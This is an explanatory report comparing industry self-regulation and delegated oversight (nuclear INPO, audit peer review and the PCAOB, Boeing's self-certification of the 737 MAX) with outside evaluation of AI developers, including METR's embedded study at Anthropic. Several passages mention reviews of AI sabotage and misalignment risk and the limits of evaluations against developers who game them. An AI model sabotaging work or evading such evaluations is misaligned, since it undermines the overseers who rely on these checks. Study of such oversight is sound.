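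The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that nuclear plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and that a measure of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its earlier level. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, which may also explain these improvements. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. They also cannot check whether plants with bad grades improved faster than others, because INPO keeps its grades secret.

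The absence of another meltdown in the United States makes a very high risk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the industry is moderately or extremely safe. About 100 reactors running for 30 years amount to roughly 3,000 reactor-years. The chance of seeing no meltdown in that time would be about 5% if the true risk were one per 1,000 reactor-years, and 37% if it were one per 3,000.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

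### Why oil companies could not simply copy INPO

The Deepwater Horizon commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute on INPO's principles, but warned against copying every part of the model. Nuclear operators use a few known designs at fixed sites, while oil companies range from global corporations to small independents, move rigs between very different geological conditions, and use technology that they guard from one another. Michael Bromwich, who led the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that could reveal proprietary information. Executives also needed assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

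Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary". That may be true of a lesson from an accident, but safety is harder to separate from trade secrets when the inspector has to examine the technology itself.

The American Petroleum Institute already had technical expertise and wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could meet. The commission therefore insisted that any new safety institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute.

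Rees's history gives some reason for optimism, since the nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island. Officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself". Some of the cohesion that made INPO possible must have come from the accident, and perhaps from INPO itself. But most utilities at the time sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by showing visitors how they ran a control room. Musk wants AI companies to test each other's models, and these companies are more like oil companies, because their competitors would be inspecting an unreleased product.

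### How accounting firms reviewed each other

An audit firm examines a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on whether they are reliable. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, traces peer review among American audit firms to a series of corporate collapses and frauds in the 1960s and 1970s. A congressional subcommittee called for government inspection. The profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), prevented this by starting a voluntary programme in 1977. Its members voted down compulsory reviews once, then accepted them in January 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, threatened to start its own inspections.

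Reviewers visited each firm every three years. They interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits to judge whether the firm's system of quality control was sound. The AICPA then published the reviewers' opinion. A firm could ask the AICPA or an association of firms to put together a team, but more than 90% picked another firm to do the review. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, but longer chains were possible. For example, PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed KPMG, which reviewed Ernst & Young.

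A five-member Public Oversight Board, funded by the firms' dues, supervised the reviews, but its power was limited. In December 1999 the SEC asked the board to check whether firms were obeying the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. A few weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of such rules. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the AICPA section that ran the programme then refused, in 2000, to pay for the checks. The firms agreed to a smaller version, but by January 2002 they had not handed over documents the board had requested in July 2001. This was one reason the board voted to disband that month.

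### The review of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Deloitte reviewed Andersen, which earned about $1 million a week in audit and consultancy fees from the energy company Enron, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced that it would correct four years of accounts. Deloitte extended the review to the Houston office that had audited Enron, and examined Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction involved. But it did not look at the Enron audits, because the programme's rules normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

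Deloitte's review of Andersen criticised how the firm documented some procedures and communicated with clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the auditor. *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (Accountancy Age, 2002) reports that Deloitte still gave Andersen a favourable opinion overall. The review covered 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards (Los Angeles Times, *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*). The oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review and agreed with the result. The board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at Andersen until 1981.

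Deloitte's opinion may even have been correct, since it concerned Andersen's general system. The Public Oversight Board stressed that such an opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare disaster. If one audit in a thousand were disastrously bad, a random sample of 240 would include a bad one only about 21% of the time. But in this case the rules kept the reviewers away from the audit that everybody knew they should look at.

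In reviews among the largest firms, SEC staff found what they considered major mistakes, which the reviewers' final assessments often ignored, according to a newspaper report cited by CNN (2002). But some reviewers were severe. CFO describes a letter that called PricewaterhouseCoopers' findings about KPMG the worst from a large firm's peer review in 15 years.

### A public inspector

In early 2002 the five largest accounting firms promised to deal with conflicts of interest and change some of their practices, as PBS NewsHour's *Taking Account* reported. But that summer Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB's own employees inspect firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others every three years. The PCAOB is formally a private body, but the SEC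 oversees it and public companies pay most of its budget, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding.

The act also bars audit firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. Without the ban, an auditor might check its own work, or overlook a problem in the accounts to protect its consultancy fees. Many kinds of tax work remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them. Clients also still pay for their own audits, so the act left auditors' main source of income unchanged.

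### Evidence on both systems

The best evidence in favour of accounting peer review comes from Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*. They studied 1,001 reviews issued between 1997 and 2003, and reasoned that clients would ignore the reviewers' opinions if these contained no real information. Over the year after their review, firms with clean opinions gained a net 3.5% in clients, those with significant but not serious weaknesses lost 0.3%, and those with serious weaknesses lost 6.8%.

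The reviewers probably told clients something new. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and client changes in the year before the reviews came out, which suggests that clients were not simply leaving firms that already had bad reputations. They also found that clients responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves.

The result mostly concerns small firms. Half of the firms in the sample had 25 or fewer staff, and about a third audited no public companies. Hilary and Lennox left Andersen out because its review ended as the Enron scandal was unfolding. Their study therefore cannot show how well reviewers detected serious failures at the largest firms, where a mistake could do the most damage.

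Löhlein compares 47 studies of peer review and PCAOB inspection. Several found that peer reviewers noticed real differences in quality. For example, Casterella and colleagues found that firms whose reviewers found more weaknesses also faced more malpractice claims. Other studies found that firms could avoid proper scrutiny. Lennox and Pittman showed that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad opinion. In a survey by Russell and Armitage, almost half the firms said they had worked on the papers selected for review before handing them over, and a fifth said they had been able to choose which audits the reviewers saw.

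Reviewers do not seem to go easy on rivals. Both Hilary and Lennox and a later study by Anantharaman found that reviewers were more likely to give an unfavourable opinion to a nearby firm, which was probably competing with them for clients. The reviewers may have looked harder at competitors or treated them unfairly, and we cannot tell which from the opinions alone. Anantharaman also found that firms that chose their own reviewers got better results than firms whose review teams were picked by the AICPA, although an earlier study found no difference.

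It is harder to say whether the PCAOB improved audits. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they infer it from signs such as measures drawn from the accounts of the inspected firms' clients. Löhlein concludes that both peer review and public inspection are associated with better audits, but that the findings conflict on many points. Ragothaman found that PCAOB reports listed more weaknesses than even unfavourable peer reviews, but Löhlein warns that such comparisons give entirely different results depending on which peer reviews the researcher includes.

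Some expertise may have been lost in the move to a public inspector. Glover and colleagues describe individual cases in which PCAOB inspectors overlooked the riskiest part of an audit or reached a wrong conclusion because they lacked experience in the field. Houston and Stefaniak surveyed partners at large firms, most of whom thought the inspectors understood the firms' methods less well than internal reviewers did. These partners had an interest in saying so, and firms that received criticism were especially likely to question the inspectors' competence.

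Clients may also learn less from the PCAOB's reports than they did from peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman found no significant relationship between the reports and the number of clients that smaller firms gained or lost. This may be because the PCAOB gives no overall grade and publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within a year. The PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* acknowledges that the public reports have covered only the most serious categories of deficiency.

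An inspector's own figures can be hard to interpret. In 2022 and 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they checked at the four largest firms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026). The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The audits may have improved, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient. If 25% of audits were deficient in both 2024 and 2025, inspectors would have produced the same figures by reporting 80% of the deficient audits in the first year and 32% in the second.

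Leniency is a realistic possibility. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings*, a law firm's advice to auditors, argues that new leaders at the SEC and the PCAOB have made this the best time yet to dispute inspectors' findings. Outsiders cannot settle the question by looking for errors in the companies' accounts. The PCAOB explains that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong, and that its inspectors usually cannot tell whether they are, because they see only the auditor's records and the company's public information.

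### Why the outcomes differed

Accounting firms shared a reputation, as nuclear operators did, and Congress took self-regulation away from good and bad firms alike. But an accounting firm could also gain from a rival's failure. Clients left Andersen for its competitors after the Enron scandal, and Hilary and Lennox had to exclude those moves from their data. A utility won no customers when another company's plant failed, and it could expect stricter rules for its own plants. A serious accident with an AI model might help or hurt the developer's rivals, depending on whether the public blamed that developer or all of them.

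An accounting firm could choose its reviewer and replace one who had criticised it. This mattered more than rivalry, which does not seem to have weakened the reviews, since the likely competitors were the harsher reviewers. INPO assembles its own teams, and a utility that dislikes the result cannot look for a friendlier inspector without risking its insurance.

INPO is more secretive towards the public than peer review in accounting is, but its inspectors see more and every chief executive learns every grade. The secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to talk to inspectors, but it also has a serious drawback. In 1985, people living near Peach Bottom could not find out that the industry's own experts had given the plant their lowest grade, so they could not demand action.

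The nuclear and accounting systems differed most clearly in what happened to firms that ignored their reviewers. Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO for years but had to comply when the NRC ordered its plant shut. The large accounting firms withheld documents from their oversight board for six months, and the board responded only by dissolving itself. The SEC could read the peer reviewers' files but had no inspectors of its own to take over. It had no more success with investment banks. In 2004 it let the largest ones assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market.

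## Boeing employees certifying Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can enforce its decisions, unlike the accounting profession's oversight board. It has its own engineers and inspectors, and manufacturers cannot sell an aircraft in the United States until the FAA has certified it. But it leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers' employees, because they know the aircraft best. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

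### How the FAA delegates certification

An airliner's design needs a type certificate from the FAA, and each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA can delegate work on both. To get a design certified, the manufacturer must show that each system complies with FAA rules, and an authorised employee of the manufacturer checks the evidence on the FAA's behalf. The FAA then reviews this work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the type certificate.

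The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, but it used to appoint the individual engineers itself, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. These engineers, some employed by manufacturers and others working as independent consultants, dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created a programme under which it authorises whole companies and lets experienced ones choose the people. Boeing appointed about 1,500 authorised employees with little FAA involvement. It also paid and supervised them, and its managers passed their concerns on to the FAA, which wanted to field fewer questions.

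After the crashes, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the rules for Boeing's authorised employees. They first had to try to settle any question within Boeing's certification unit. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand one of its documented methods for showing compliance, and they then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

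Federal law lets the FAA delegate because its staff is limited, and the FAA relied on delegation more as aircraft became more complex. Congress encouraged this, and in 2012 it told the FAA to work with industry on problems with certification, including inconsistent interpretations of the rules. A committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee made recommendations, and the FAA responded with changes that included expanding delegation. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

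The FAA already knew that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. In its investigations of Boeing, it had found that people who should have represented the FAA were representing the company. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its certification unit would not advocate for the company.

### MCAS

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines and their placement made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

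In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised employees knew of the result, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the documents containing the result.

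In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised employee agreed with the plan. Boeing had a financial interest in avoiding extra training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders by January 2017, so the discount would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

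The FAA initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers to review, but later delegated that review to Boeing. Across the whole project, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS more powerful. It had designed the system for tight turns at high speed, but test flights showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could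 not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's documents did not explain it clearly to FAA engineers. Boeing had scattered its description across revisions of documents for the older 737, and had not updated several of them to cover low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis, without the detailed assumptions, too late to influence the design.

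One of the assumptions was about how quickly pilots react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who responded in four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees of movement, and one who took 10 seconds would have to correct more than twice as much. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and some evidence that pilots take much longer when a fault surprises them. To catch this mistake, the FAA would have needed to question its own guidance as well as Boeing's use of it.

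Some of Boeing's authorised employees noticed the danger. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an authorised employee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted these concerns, which did not reach the FAA. Even the MAX's chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the House committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded so slowly.

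On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's flight the day before, but an extra pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

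### Three explanations for the failure

The first explanation is that Boeing's authorised employees had a conflict of interest. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The survey measured what respondents felt, not how often anyone approved something they should have rejected, and employees who felt under pressure may have been more or less likely to reply. But Boeing had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, and the FAA also found undue pressure after interviewing authorised employees.

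A faulty alert provides stronger evidence, because an authorised employee took part in the decision. In August 2017, Boeing told its supplier that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The authorised employee agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft and acknowledged the fault only after the Lion Air crash. Safety regulations did not require the alert, but it was part of the FAA-approved design, so Boeing had to provide a working one.

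The second explanation is that the FAA no longer had enough expertise to check Boeing's work. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience. The FAA also had very few specialists in how pilots interact with automated systems, and such specialists might have questioned the four-second assumption.

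But the FAA sometimes had the expertise and did not use it. The House committee found that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on rudder cables for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. They answered after the crashes, which may have made them more critical. The managers' decisions are evidence of capture, in which an overseer's judgement gradually shifts towards the interests of those it oversees, and hiring more engineers would not have solved that problem.

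The third explanation is poor communication. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. An authorised employee could therefore follow every rule and still leave the FAA uninformed. FAA offices also failed to share information with one another.

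The most direct cause was a failure of communication, since people at Boeing knew about each main danger before the FAA certified the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That judgement was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the FAA's engineers would have had reason to examine a control surface that Boeing was using in a new way.

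The conflict of interest helps explain the poor communication. Boeing's staff chose a description of MCAS that would attract less scrutiny, and a Boeing employee who was supposed to act for the FAA went along with it. A stricter duty to disclose would have helped, but the people deciding what was important enough to disclose would still have worked for Boeing. The FAA's lack of expertise made it less likely to notice what was missing.

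Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international reviewers and the inspector general also found serious gaps in the FAA's understanding of MCAS. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the MAX after the crashes.

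### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and flying became much safer while they did so. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is inherently reckless.

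But the American safety record does not show that delegation made flying safer, since aircraft technology, pilot training and air traffic control may also have contributed. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated the planes. In May 2019, two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still citing the record of one death in 10 years.

Much of the improvement also came before Boeing began choosing its own authorised employees. The House committee identifies the 787 and the MAX as aircraft developed under this newer programme, and the FAA grounded both. It grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires. Accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had not noticed the omission. Two aircraft are too few to condemn the programme, especially as both had new technology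 that might have caused trouble under any system. But they are better evidence about it than the safety record of older designs.

Defenders of delegation are right that the FAA could not do all the work itself. Boeing had about 33 authorised employees for every person in the FAA office that oversaw them. Hiring enough specialists to replace them would be very expensive, particularly if the FAA had to match industry pay as INPO does. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accordingly did not recommend ending delegation. It concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved.

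The programme was originally meant to delegate routine, low-risk work so that FAA engineers could study new or critical features. This requires the FAA to recognise which features are new. By November 2016 it was keeping only 12 of the 91 tasks on the MAX. If the FAA had chosen those 12 at random, it would have had about a 13% chance of keeping the task with the most dangerous mistake. Knowledgeable engineers could do much better, but a misleading description from the manufacturer could make their chances worse than random.

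A regulator therefore needs enough expertise to decide what to delegate and to notice when an answer is incomplete. It may lose that expertise if it delegates too much, because engineers learn by doing the work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that some FAA engineers lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been so little involved. Government evaluators of AI models could face the same problem if they relied on developers' summaries.

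Unions representing FAA staff had raised similar concerns in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. They objected to a plan to move engineers from checking designs before approval to auditing them afterwards, and warned that audits were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the inspector general had found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight often turned up paperwork errors rather than serious safety problems.

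### Reform and the return of Boeing's authority

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt with all three causes of the failure. Manufacturers of large airliners still choose and pay their authorised employees, but the FAA must approve each one, and managers who interfere with their work face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can operate flight controls without a pilot's command, and the FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. The law also authorised money for the FAA to hire more specialists.

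In February 2021, after the law had passed, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's authorised employees and was struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) quotes the conclusion that "much work remains".

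In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-flight. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an optional emergency exit. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed it at the factory for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. The fault was in how Boeing had built that aircraft, not in the design the FAA had approved.

The accident suggests that using government inspectors would not solve the problem. The FAA had been issuing all the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft since 2019, so its inspectors had cleared this one to fly. By the time the aircraft was finished, an interior wall covered the place where the bolts were missing. A later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw production of the 737 and 787, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal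 Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month, and by summer 2026 it had raised the limit to 47. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA has also returned Boeing's authority to certify finished aircraft. The FAA had taken that authority away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all of them from the following week. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) says the decision followed an eight-month safety review.

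This change covers only the final check on each aircraft. Boeing's employees had never stopped doing the work on designs, where the mistakes over MCAS occurred. The FAA says that its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, which makes sense after the door-plug accident. It also says that Boeing's staff and its own were reaching similar findings when they took turns doing the final check. That is some evidence that Boeing's staff were not being lenient, but they knew that the FAA was deciding whether to restore their authority. Both groups could also have missed the same faults if these, like the missing bolts, were out of sight by the final check.

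## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to try embedded evaluation, in which people from an outside organisation work inside a developer with some of the access its staff have, but answer to their own employer. This reverses the arrangement at Boeing, where authorised employees of the manufacturer act for the regulator. None of the outside organisations builds frontier models, so their work tests whether people who don't build them can assess them well.

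So far only one long assessment, METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, has led to a public report. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November, but they have yet to publish their findings.

### From brief tests to a desk inside the company

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California. It began as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had previously worked at OpenAI. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million that it received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors for large charitable projects. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access to models and free tokens. It uses these for research and engineering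 as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would disrupt more than a single assessment.

At first METR mainly tested models shortly before their release, often in a hurry. In spring 2025 it complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. That summer OpenAI gave METR more information, answering a checklist of questions about GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

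METR then moved from testing models to checking developers' arguments about them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's staff saw both the full report and the redacted public version, and judged the redactions justified on balance. But METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

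These reviews became more critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the company's models. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and argued that such surveys rarely give accurate answers. It had evidence for this from an experiment it published in 2025, in which experienced programmers believed that the AI tools of the time had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

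METR also began to compare companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. Anthropic had even more control over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which followed older terms. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method in response to its comments.

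In September 2026, Amodei promised stronger outside assessment of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that they can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive details.

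Supporters of embedded evaluation want outsiders to see problems that arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger then depends partly on how the company supervises the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, adds that developers can show outsiders more sensitive material on their own premises, where they can keep it more secure.

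### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

If AI systems help to build better AI systems, a company's models could start to improve faster than anyone can check them. METR tried to measure how far this had gone at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

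METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw test scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but neither asked for nor received the chance to try those models themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but still gave METR more than METR had expected. The study began two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it shows only what good evaluators can do with records and interviews.

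The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, so that it could place them on the same timeline as the public ones.

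The ratio's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

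METR combined this measurement with its other evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The finding applies to tasks with clear answers, but research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking.

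METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, that guess implies it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. The interviews supported a large role for AI but did not establish how large. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this figure little weight, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same computers to run them.

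METR also compared these findings with Anthropic's public risk report from August, in which the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Although the public wording was not false, it left out that Anthropic could not rule out a factor above two.

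In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' study, wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed.

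On 10 November, five days after METR published its study and its review, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, and did not concede that its current models had crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's work may have played a part, but Anthropic's own forecasts could have led it to the same decision.

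### Competence without building

METR's study is evidence that evaluators need not be building frontier models while they evaluate them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because METR worked from his company's data and interviewed his colleagues. But he was well placed to spot a mistake and had a reason to point one out.

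The review of Anthropic's February report gives better evidence, because METR found fault with the company's reasoning. This required skill in designing surveys and interpreting data, not experience of training a large model. Anthropic's staff have no obvious advantage there, and METR had run the relevant experiment. The companies may have the most expertise in AI overall, as a White House official told Curi, but an outsider can know more about how to measure AI's effects.

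According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before the study. He argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that ability had jumped once and the pace of progress had not otherwise changed. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. Without inside access, the same experts would have had much weaker grounds for their conclusion.

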